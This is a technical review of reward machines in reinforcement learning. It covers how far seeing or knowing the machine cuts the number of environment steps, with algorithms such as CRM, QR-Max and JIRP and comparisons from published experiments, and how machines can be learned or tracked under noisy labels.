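A short description of the reward saves no environment steps if the learner can't see or use any part of it. If the learner can read the description, a longer one requires more computation but no more environment steps.

Experiments with reward machines usually give the learner several advantages at once:

- The description of the reward is short.
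- The learner knows the reward in advance, even for situations it has never met.
- What it learns about the environment in one machine state also counts in the others.
- It sees the current machine state, which can show how far it has got with the task.

### A hidden sequence of ten actions

Suppose an agent has four actions and each episode lasts ten steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 for one sequence of ten actions, chosen at random in advance, and 0 for any other. The environment has a single state, and each step's label is the action the agent took.

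The reward machine has 11 non-terminal states: one for each number of correct actions so far, from zero to nine, and one for having made a mistake. With four labels, it has 44 entries. A table of all full sequences has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, so the machine is about 24,000 times smaller.

If the learner sees only the reward, the machine's small size doesn't help. Each failed attempt rules out only the sequence tried, so the learner has to try sequences one by one, which takes about 524,000 episodes on average. Knowing that the reward comes from an 11-state machine of this kind doesn't help either, because each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences has such a machine.

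Learning theorists call this problem a combination lock. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares an H-step version to a bandit problem with |A|^(H−1) options, because the agent's observations reveal nothing until the last step. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) uses a hidden sequence to prove that a learner may have to try most of the possibilities. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021), a lock typically needs |A|^H states as an ordinary MDP but only about H if the states are hidden. A small machine with hidden states can therefore be as hard to learn as a much larger table.

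Now suppose the learner also sees the machine state after each action, but doesn't know the machine's rules. If it can recognise the mistake state, it can find the sequence one action at a time. Each stage has three wrong actions, and ruling one out takes an episode, so the learner needs at most 31 episodes, and 16 on average. Even if the states are meaningless names, it can try a new combination of machine state and action in every episode, so it needs at most 44 episodes.

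However, the learner has to use the machine state to direct its exploration. Tabular Q-learning on the product MDP also receives this state, but if all its estimates start at 0 and it breaks ties at random, it acts randomly until it gets its first reward, which takes 1,048,576 episodes on average.

With the machine's rules, the learner can find the correct sequence from random actions. Whenever the agent takes the correct tenth action, CRM's copy for "nine correct" earns the reward. The next time the agent takes the correct ninth action, the copy for "eight correct" gets a positive value, and so on back to the start. Each stage takes four steps on average, so the learner has learned the whole sequence after about 40 steps, or four episodes. A planner that reads either the machine or the million-row table needs no episodes.

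| What the learner has | Description of the reward | Average episodes to find the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 44 entries, hidden | about 524,000 |
| Machine state, with systematic exploration | 44 entries, hidden | 16 |
| Machine, with CRM and random actions | 44 entries, known | about 4 |
| Machine, with a planner | 44 entries, known | 0 |
| Table of all sequences, with a planner | 1,048,576 rows, known | 0 |

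### What a signal of progress is worth

Seeing the machine state cuts the search in this example by a factor of about 33,000. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that feedback during an episode can exponentially reduce the number of episodes needed, even when the reward doesn't depend on the past. In their example, episodes last two steps, the learner knows the transition probabilities, and the reward follows a formula with d unknown parameters. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best return, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d.

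Learning from a single reward at the end doesn't always take this many episodes. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm for such rewards that needs a number of episodes proportional to H³/ε² and to the environment's coverability, which measures how widely different policies can spread over states and actions. The guarantee requires a suitable set of candidate value and reward functions. On the product MDP, coverability is at most |S||U||A|, or 11,232 for an office task with 26 machine states. In the ten-action example, a learner that doesn't see the machine state has to treat every history as a separate state, which raises coverability to 4¹⁰. Seeing the machine state can therefore make learning much easier even when the reward comes only at the end.

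It is harder to tell what a progress signal contributes when the learner is a neural network. In the invisible-path experiment of *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, the reward for progress helped the RetNet network a lot but did not help a network without memory, which stayed at 5% to 6%. Two older kinds of recurrent network, GRU and LSTM, improved only from 14% to 31% and 26% respectively. The progress signal was of little use to an agent that couldn't remember what it had learned about the path. A visible machine state gives the agent both a sign of progress and a memory of the part of the past that affects the reward.

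Part of the benefit may come from more exploration. A bonus for unfamiliar observations, which contains no information about the path, raised RetNet's success rate from 16% to 56% by itself. When the researchers instead added a small penalty for stepping off the path, every network's success rate fell to zero, although the penalty didn't change the best policy. Adding the bonus alongside the penalty brought RetNet back to 55%.

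### A known table allows the same updates

Toro Icarte and colleagues contrast the reward machine with a black-box reward function, which the agent can query only for its current situation. CRM also requires access to the next machine state and reward for any other combination of machine state and label, but the program can store this information in any form.

For the coffee task, a table over augmented states could replace the reward machine. It would have one row for each pair of machine state ū and next cell s′, listing the next machine state and the reward. After a real step to s′, the learner looks up the rows for s′ and makes exactly the same updates as it would with the machine. It stores 216 rows instead of 18 entries and a labelling function, but it needs the same number of environment steps.

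A short description usually also means a small |U|, but whether that saves samples depends on the learner. Suppose the designer's coffee machine also counts steps from 0 to 49 repeatedly, without changing the rewards. It now has 100 non-terminal states instead of two, and the Q-table grows from 864 entries to 43,200.

A structure-blind learner has to learn the value of each move separately for each count, so each entry gets about a fiftieth of the experience. CRM updates all 100 machine states after every step. The 50 duplicates of "carrying coffee" all receive the same reward, and their next states are also duplicates of one another. If duplicates start with equal estimates, they therefore stay equal, as long as all the updates in a step use the estimates from before that step.

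Given the same random choices, the agent behaves exactly as it would with the two-state machine. It makes 50 times as many updates but needs no extra environment steps. With tabular learning, removing redundant machine states therefore saves samples for a learner that can't read the machine, but saves CRM only computing time. This argument doesn't carry over to the deep versions of CRM, because a neural network may treat the duplicate states differently.

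### Sharing the environment without knowing the machine

QR-Max, the model-based algorithm of Trapasso and colleagues, shares what it learns about the environment across machine states without knowing the machine's rules. The agent observes s and u, and the algorithm relies on the split of the product MDP's transition probabilities into an environment factor and a machine factor:

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) · τ(u′ | u, s′).

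Here τ(u′ | u, s′) is the probability that the machine moves from u to u′ when the environment arrives in s′. R-Max, the algorithm that QR-Max extends, would estimate the left-hand side separately for every combination of s, u and a. QR-Max estimates the two factors on the right and works as follows:

1. Every value q(s, u, a) starts at R_max/(1 − γ), the highest possible return, where R_max is the largest reward for a single step.
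2. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Untested actions look attractive because their values are still at the maximum.
3. The algorithm records the step twice: under (s, a), it notes the next state s′ and any reward that depends only on the environment, and under (u, s′), it notes the next machine state u′ and the machine's reward.
4. A record for (s, a) counts as known after m_E visits, and a record for (u, s′) after m_U visits.
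5. Whenever a record becomes known, the algorithm plans again with its current estimates.

The planning step repeatedly applies

q(s, u, a) = r_E(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · [ r_U(u, s′) + γ · Σ τ̂(u′ | u, s′) · max q(s′, u′, a′) ],

where the outer sum runs over s′ and the inner one over u′. The hats mark estimates, and r_E and r_U are the average recorded rewards. A combination (s, u, a) keeps its maximum value until the algorithm knows the record for (s, a) and the records for u with every next state it has seen follow (s, a).

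Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which the policy is not within ε of optimal is at most of order

(h · N/β) · log(N/δ), where N = |S||A|m_E + |S||U|m_U.

In this formula, h is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and β = ε(1 − γ)/(2R_max). If the current policy isn't close to optimal, it reaches an unknown record within h steps with probability at least β. After N such visits, no unknown records are left.

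For R-Max on the product MDP, N is |S||U||A|m. In the office, with 108 cells, four actions, 26 machine states and a threshold of 39 for the environment, the totals are:

- QR-Max: 108 × 4 × 39 + 108 × 26 × 1 = 19,656
- R-Max: 108 × 26 × 4 × 39 = 438,048

QR-Max needs about 22 times fewer visits if the machine is deterministic, because one observation of each transition is then enough. If the machine were probabilistic and its records also needed 39 visits each, QR-Max's total would rise to 126,360, and the saving would fall to a factor of 3.5.

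The threshold of 39 comes from Trapasso and colleagues' experiments, not from their theorem. For γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires more than 12 million visits to each cell-action pair. The theorem explains why sharing helps, but it doesn't predict the number of steps in the experiments.

Trapasso and colleagues also extend QR-Max to continuous states by grouping them with a hash function that tends to put nearby states together. In continuous versions of the office and Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, this method came close to the best policy in about 50 episodes, while DQN needed more than 500. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because DQN also differs in how it explores and represents values.

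### Taking the advantages apart

The tabular experiments come closer to separating the advantages. QR-MaxRM is QR-Max with the machine's rules supplied in advance, so it can also make counterfactual updates. Trapasso and colleagues compared both with R-Max and QRM on three tasks in which the agent's moves sometimes fail. Every learner saw the machine state. Training stopped once a statistical test could no longer distinguish the learned policy's returns from those of an optimal policy. The table gives the average number of environment steps over ten runs:

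| Learner | Shares environment data | Knows the machine's rules | 10 × 10 grid | 12 × 9 office | 15 × 15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Max | No | No | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QR-Max | Yes | No | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-MaxRM | Yes | Yes | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |
| QRM | Yes, through copies | Yes | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |

R-Max and QR-Max differ only in whether they share what they learn about the environment. Sharing reduced the number of steps by factors of 3.4, 11.2 and 4.1. The largest reduction was in the office environment, where the agent had to visit A, B, C and D in order, then collect coffee and mail, then go to the office. The reward machine for this task has eight non-terminal states.

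QRM had access to the reward machine's rules but needed more steps than QR-Max on all three tasks. The gap was widest in the maze, the task with two coffee makers, where QRM spent millions of steps delivering the less valuable coffee because it was nearer. Having the rules did not make up for QRM's weaker exploration. It takes a random action 10% of the time, whereas QR-Max directs its exploration toward what it hasn't tested.

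Trapasso and colleagues also ran five office tasks on each of three maps, with 30 runs per task. These experiments add tabular Q-learning on the product MDP and R-MaxRM, a version of R-Max that knows the machine and copies each real step to every machine state. The next table shows how many times fewer steps the second learner in each pair needed, with the tasks grouped by their number of non-terminal machine states:

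| Change of learner | Advantage gained | 2 states | 4 states | 8 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning to QRM | Counterfactual replay | 1.5–1.9 | 2.6–3.6 | 5.5–6.1 |
| R-Max to QR-Max | Shared environment data | 1.6–2.8 | 3.2–5.1 | 7.5–9.9 |
| QR-Max to R-MaxRM | Knowledge of the machine's rules | 1.1–1.5 | 1.0–1.3 | 1.2–1.3 |
| R-MaxRM to QR-MaxRM | None expected | 2.0–2.8 | 3.8–5.1 | 7.4–8.8 |

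Every learner had to reach the same standard, so these figures quantify the benefit of counterfactual replay, which the learning curves of Toro Icarte and colleagues do not. With eight machine states, replay cut the number of steps to about a sixth. The saving from sharing environment data grew roughly in proportion to the number of machine states, |U|. The maps stayed the same as the machines grew, but the tasks also became longer, so machine size may not be the only cause of the larger saving.

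Once the learner shared environment data across machine states, knowing the machine's rules saved at most a third of the steps. This is plausible because QR-Max can learn each rule of a deterministic machine from one observation. Most of the benefit came from seeing the machine state and knowing that it doesn't affect the environment.

QR-MaxRM was faster than R-MaxRM by a factor close to |U|. This is puzzling because both know the machine and can use every visit to (s, a) for all machine states, so they should need about the same number of steps. QR-MaxRM also needed fewer steps for harder tasks. On the 12 × 9 map, it learned the coffee delivery in 10,964 steps and the eight-state task in 4,107, although an optimal policy takes about 21 steps to complete the first and 78 to complete the second.

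QR-MaxRM may count every counterfactual copy as a separate visit. With eight machine states, a cell-action pair would then reach the threshold of 39 after only five real visits. Trapasso and colleagues report that the number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, so this would produce the observed pattern. If QR-MaxRM does count this way, much of its lead comes from relying on less evidence about the environment, and R-MaxRM is a better guide to the value of knowing the machine.

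Trapasso and colleagues summarise their results by saying that giving R-Max and QR-Max the reward machine reduces steps 10- to 50-fold, but their figures for the 15 tasks show reductions of 1.8- to 12-fold.

### Learning for any known reward

Lin and Zhang prove a more general result about known rewards. They consider an agent that first explores without any reward and only afterwards receives a description of one, which may depend on the whole history in any way. No small reward machine has to exist. The method has three stages:

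1. For each environment state s, the agent practises reaching s, using an artificial reward of 1 for being there. This produces a collection of policies that together reach every state that isn't very hard to reach.
2. The agent follows randomly chosen policies from this collection and estimates p from the transitions it observes.
3. A planner receives the estimate and the reward description and computes a policy, without further contact with the environment.

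If the planner's policies are within α of the best return for the model it receives, the final policy is within ε + α of optimal with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is at most

|S|⁵|A|³H²G²/ε² + |S|⁴|A|H⁴G/ε,

where G is the largest total reward that any trajectory can earn. The size of the reward description doesn't appear. For a reward machine, α can be zero, because value iteration solves the product MDP exactly.

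The proof relies on comparing the same policy in the real environment and in the estimated one. Its expected return differs between them by at most

G · Σ |p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)| · μ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all steps of the episode and all transitions, and μ(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes a in s at that step. The reward enters only through G. If the estimates are good wherever a policy is likely to go, they are good enough for every reward with the same G.

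This does not contradict *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, which notes that general history-dependent processes are not learnable in this sense. In those processes, the transitions can also depend on the whole history, whereas in Lin and Zhang's setting they depend only on the current state and action, and the planner knows the reward. The learner in the ten-action example has no such guarantee because it never receives a description of its reward.

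A polynomial number of episodes can still be far too many. For the office, with 100-step episodes, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term of the bound alone is nearly 10¹⁸ episodes. Bounds for ordinary Markovian rewards are much lower. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) shows that preparing for every such reward takes on the order of |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes if the transition probabilities can change from step to step. Earlier algorithms achieve this, up to logarithmic factors.

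With rewards of up to 1 per step, so that G = H, Lin and Zhang's first term is larger by a factor of |S|³|A|²H, or about two billion for the office. Their bound is higher although they assume that transition probabilities stay the same from step to step, which should make the problem easier. They attribute this to needing to control the error for every combination of s, a and s′, whereas a Markovian reward allows a tighter analysis based on the value of the next state. It is unclear how much of the gap is unavoidable.

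Ridel and Cohen's results also indicate how many samples a learner saves by knowing a Markovian reward before exploring. If the reward comes from a known list of moderate size, the main term in the number of samples falls to |S||A|H³/ε², which matches the lower bound for learning a single reward. Preparing for every possible reward therefore takes |S| times as many samples, or 108 times as many in the office.

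A very long reward description mainly makes planning harder. In the version of the office where moves can fail, ten-step episodes have up to 62 billion histories. If the reward is an arbitrary table with a row for each history, a planner may have to read nearly every row, because any row could contain the only large reward. For 20-step episodes, the table grows to about 4 × 10²¹ rows, too many for any computer to read. With the two-state reward machine for the coffee task, the planner has to consider only 864 combinations of cell, machine state and action at each step.

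## What if the machine must be learned or its labels are wrong?

The sample savings from a reward machine depend on a correct machine and an error-free labelling function. An agent can learn a small machine from its own experience and still do much better than agents without one, though finding the machine can take hours of computing. Wrong labels are harder to deal with because each error also affects the machine's later states.

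### Fitting a small machine to traces

An agent that sees labels and rewards can try to reconstruct the machine that connects them. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* does this with an algorithm called JIRP:

1. The agent runs QRM with its current guess at the machine.
2. After each episode, it compares the rewards it received with those the guessed machine gives for the same labels.
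3. If they differ, it stores the episode's trace, which is the sequence of labels and rewards.
4. It finds the smallest machine that reproduces every stored trace and continues with that one.

Step 4 uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for ways to make a logical formula true. The solver checks whether any one-state machine fits, then any two-state machine, and so on. Deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits is NP-complete, so larger problems need faster methods that may miss the smallest machine.

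In the five-step trajectory on the four-cell map, the agent enters the office twice, earning 0 the first time and 1 the second, so no one-state machine fits. A two-state machine fits if it changes state on {o}, on the empty label or on {c}. A second episode, in which the agent enters the office twice without coffee and earns nothing, rules out {o} and the empty label, leaving only {c}.

Looking for the smallest machine limits how many traces the agent needs, because there are relatively few small machines. Suppose there are N candidates and the traces are independent samples from one source. A machine that gives wrong rewards on more than a fraction ε of traces fits n of them by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). The probability that any such machine fits them all is therefore below δ once

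n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The coffee task has nine labels, rewards of 0 or 1, two non-terminal states and one end state, so N is 6¹⁸, or about 10¹⁴. With ε = δ = 0.05, about 705 traces are enough. For an arbitrary reward table over sequences of ten labels, the same formula gives 48 billion traces, more than the table's 3.5 billion sequences. JIRP's traces come from a changing policy, so the formula is only a rough guide to how many it needs.

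The formula also leaves out the time it takes to find a reward. If the agent succeeds in fewer than one episode in 20, a one-state machine that never gives a reward already meets the 5% standard. A small machine helps the agent generalise from its successes, but it doesn't help the agent achieve the first one, as with the hidden sequence of ten actions.

In a driving task with right-of-way rules, JIRP reached optimal policies within 100,000 steps. Q-learning with an augmented state and a hierarchical method still received almost no reward after up to two million steps. In the office and a Minecraft-like world, these baselines had reached only 60% of the optimal average reward by the time JIRP converged. No agent in the comparison was given the correct machine from the start, so the results show that a learned machine is useful but not how many steps learning it adds.

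### When nobody supplies the labels

JIRP still needs someone to build the event detectors. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) infers the labels and the machine together from states, actions and rewards. The method looks for conflicts, where the same move earns different rewards on different occasions. It then assigns a machine state to every step of the stored traces so that the conflicts disappear. It first minimizes the number of machine states, then the number of moves that change the machine state, which Hyde and Santos call hidden triggers.

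On the four-cell map, the first episode leaves four possible triggers, one for each move before the delivery. The second episode rules out two of them, entering the office and leaving it. No episode on this map can distinguish the other two, reaching the coffee station and leaving it for the corridor, because the agent has to do both before it can deliver.

Hyde and Santos tested the method on four office tasks, with ten trials each, and the agent learned to perform all of them optimally:

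| Task | Stored traces | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Mail | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Coffee and mail | 39 | 4,200 seconds |
| Patrol A to D | 44 | 12,000 seconds |

The agent explored for 90,000 episodes but stored only traces that contradicted its current machine, so these numbers are far below the number of episodes it ran.

The search was much faster when the agent was rewarded at each stage of a task instead of only at the end. In a task of cooking, eating and leaving, the solver took 4.4 seconds in total with a reward for each stage, and about 1,100 seconds with the same total reward given at the end.

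For coffee and mail, the learned machines averaged 3.2 states instead of four, because the agent sometimes settled on one order of errands and never learned that the other also worked. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a related problem that arises when the agent can reach the office only through the coffee station. The smallest machine then leaves out coffee, so it gives the right rewards in that building but would give wrong ones in a building where a second door let the agent bypass the coffee station.

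*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also does without rewards. Its program is given the environment's transition probabilities and can look up how an expert would act after any sequence of states. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. On the four-cell map, an expert in the corridor goes right at the start and left after a trip to the coffee station. Each such pair of histories constrains both the labelling function and the machine, and a SAT solver looks for a combination of the two that satisfies all the constraints.

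They prove that histories longer than |S|·u_max² steps add no constraints, where u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. The environment state, the true machine's state and the guessed machine's state can form at most |S|·u_max² combinations, so any longer history repeats one. The loop between the repeats can then be cut out, as in the earlier test for whether two machines agree.

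For a 4 × 4 grid and a four-state patrol, the limit is 256 steps. Histories of nine steps were enough in practice, but even these produced 414 million pairs, taking up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore start with shorter histories and choose which longer ones to look up. They prefer pairs that about half of the remaining candidate machines send to the same state. If the expert acts differently after the two histories in a pair, those machines are wrong.

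This active version needed 292,000 pairs and 0.15 gigabytes, and it cut the total time from about two hours to one. In 29 of 30 trials, it recovered the patrol machine and the grouping of cells, apart from their names. These savings are in memory and computing time. The experiments don't show how quickly an agent could learn the task from scratch, because the expert has already solved it and the program has exact access to the expert's policy.

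### Guards that read the observation

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) describes reward machines that need no separate labelling function. Each transition of a symbolic reward machine has a guard, a formula that the machine checks directly against the observation. For a coffee station that fills one grid square, the guard could be "x is at least 3 and below 4, and y is at least 6 and below 7". The designer still has to know where the coffee is, but doesn't have to add event detectors to the environment.

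The QSRM algorithm updates the value function of every machine state after each step, as QRM does. With the same random seeds, the two gave identical results in the discrete office, and so did their neural-network versions in the continuous one. This is expected, because replacing each formula with a label turns QSRM into QRM. Symbolic guards therefore reduce design work but not the number of environment steps needed. Both methods did far better than ordinary Q-learning, but that baseline received only the agent's position, so much of its failure comes from having no memory.

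A second algorithm, LSRM, learns the machine with a loop like JIRP's. The designer can supply a list of possible guards or only a template, such as a box with unknown edges, and a solver fills in the rest. In the discrete office, both versions reached optimal policies, and the machines they learned gave the right reward on every history that could occur. In the continuous office, the template version misplaced the edges of one box by up to 0.002 of a square's width. Its policies were good but not optimal. The same was true of agents given the correct machine from the start, so the neural networks may be the main cause of the shortfall.

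Krug and Neider prove that LSRM converges to an optimal policy in finite environments if the agent sees every possible state sequence infinitely often and the guards or templates can express the true conditions. They don't give a convergence rate. Boxes suit observations that are coordinates, but recognising a coffee machine in a camera image would require a much richer template.

### One false coffee label

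Suppose the designer's coffee machine is correct, but the coffee detector fires once by mistake as the agent walks back from the office:

| Step | Move | True label | Detected label | True machine state | State the agent assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corridor to office | {o} | {o} | u₀ | u₀ |
| 2 | office to corridor | empty | {c} | u₀ | u₁ |
| 3 | corridor to office | {o} | {o} | u₀ | "delivered" |

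The third label is correct, but the agent now counts a delivery that earned nothing. No label takes the machine from u₁ back to u₀, so correct labels in the corridor cannot fix the error. Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) that an agent that updates its machine state this way carries one mistake into all its later estimates. The error lasts until the episode ends, unless the agent happens to collect real coffee before it enters the office. Missing a real coffee does less harm, because the agent still thinks it needs coffee and can go back to the station.

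During training, the same false label also enters the counterfactual updates, because CRM detects one label per step and uses it for every copy. Suppose all estimates are already correct, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Being in the corridor is worth 0.81 without coffee and 1 with it, so going right from (office, u₀) is worth 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73. The false label changes the target to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and raises the estimate to about 0.81. The copy for u₁ is unaffected because {c} doesn't move the machine from u₁.

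In larger machines, one false label can change many copies. In the 26-state machine for the three errands, a false "A" makes the machine advance from each of the nine states where the agent has yet to start that errand. A structure-blind learner would make at most one wrong update. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) extends JIRP to uncertain labelling functions. Its algorithm also updates the value functions of all machine states after every step, so a wrong label can spread in the same way.

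These errors fade as later steps with correct labels improve the estimates, whereas a wrong machine state misdirects the agent for the rest of the episode. But if the detector keeps making the same mistake, the estimates stay wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It gives one cell of worthless iron pyrite a 60% chance of being gold, so if it treats anything above 50% as gold, it counts that pyrite as gold every time. If its rewards also came from the detected labels, the pyrite would earn the same reward as gold, and more training would not help. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent receives the true rewards during training.

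### Tracking a belief instead of a state

A more cautious agent keeps a probability for each machine state. If b(u) is its current belief and P(σ) is the probability of label σ, the new belief in u′ is

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · P(σ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′. The policy then takes the environment state and the whole belief as input.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* shows why even a good sensor's detections can be uncertain. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time and the office has two coffee stations in 108 cells. In one visit to each cell, the sensor would fire on average 1.98 times at coffee stations and 1.06 times elsewhere. When it fires, the probability of coffee is therefore 1.98/3.04, or about 65%.

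The update can also make an agent overconfident. If the agent bumps into a wall, stays in the same cell and gets the same 65% label each time, its belief that it has coffee rises to 88% after the second label and 96% after the third, although it has learned nothing new. The formula treats the labels as independent, but they all depend on whether that one cell contains coffee. Li and colleagues address this by training a model to predict the machine state from the whole history. Training requires the true machine states, which come from a correct labelling function, but the finished agent can act without one.

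Li and colleagues prove that acting with uncertain labels is equivalent to a problem in which the pair (s, u) still determines the rewards but the agent sees only its observations. The agent has to infer the machine state and can no longer rely on it as memory.

### Learning a machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, also learns the machine from noisy labels. It draws ten possible label sequences from each noisy trace and gives more weight to those that come up often. A solver then looks for the machine that minimizes the sum of its length and the weights of the sequences it fails to explain. The machine can leave some sequences unexplained because fitting every trace would make it reproduce the sensor's mistakes. The agent learns a new machine when its beliefs at the end of episodes too often disagree with the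 actual outcomes, so it must know for certain when an episode is over and whether it succeeded.

Prob-IRM was tested in the office and the water world, with noise in the sensor for the task's first event (or both first events, in the coffee-and-mail task). A detection was correct with a probability of 100%, 90% or 80%. With two coffee stations in 108 cells, even the 80% setting corresponds to a sensor that errs on only about one step in 200.

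In the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task, Prob-IRM matched an agent with a correct handmade machine at every noise level, but took longer because it first had to learn its own. On the task of visiting A, B, C and D, Prob-IRM did well with sensors at 100% and 90% but worse at 80%. It also solved all three water-world tasks. A method that learned machines without allowing for noise did well in the office with perfect sensors but worse with noisy ones. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that tampering with labels can also mislead well-trained agents.

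In the coffee task, the learned machine did better than the correct one when every relevant sensor was noisy. At each step, the correct machine shifted a little probability from "no coffee yet" to "delivered", in case the agent had picked up and delivered the coffee without detecting either event. This probability built up over a long episode, and the program stopped the episode too early. It built up more slowly with the learned machine.

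Longer tasks were much harder. At the 80% setting, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five, because traces without errors become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. The solver's share of the running time also grew, from below 1% for the two delivery tasks to an average of 27% for visiting A to D at 80%, with 75% in the worst run.

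These experiments also include a recurrent network, which receives the noisy labels and must learn its own memory. It failed all three office tasks, even with perfect sensors, and the water-world task with four balls. It eventually solved the two tasks with three balls, but more slowly than Prob-IRM. This is some of the clearest evidence that agents need fewer samples with a machine state than with raw history, although the machine-based agents also received shaping rewards. Prob-IRM trains its policy with PPO, an on-policy method that makes no counterfactual copies, so the results don't show how much of CRM's saving would remain under the same noise.
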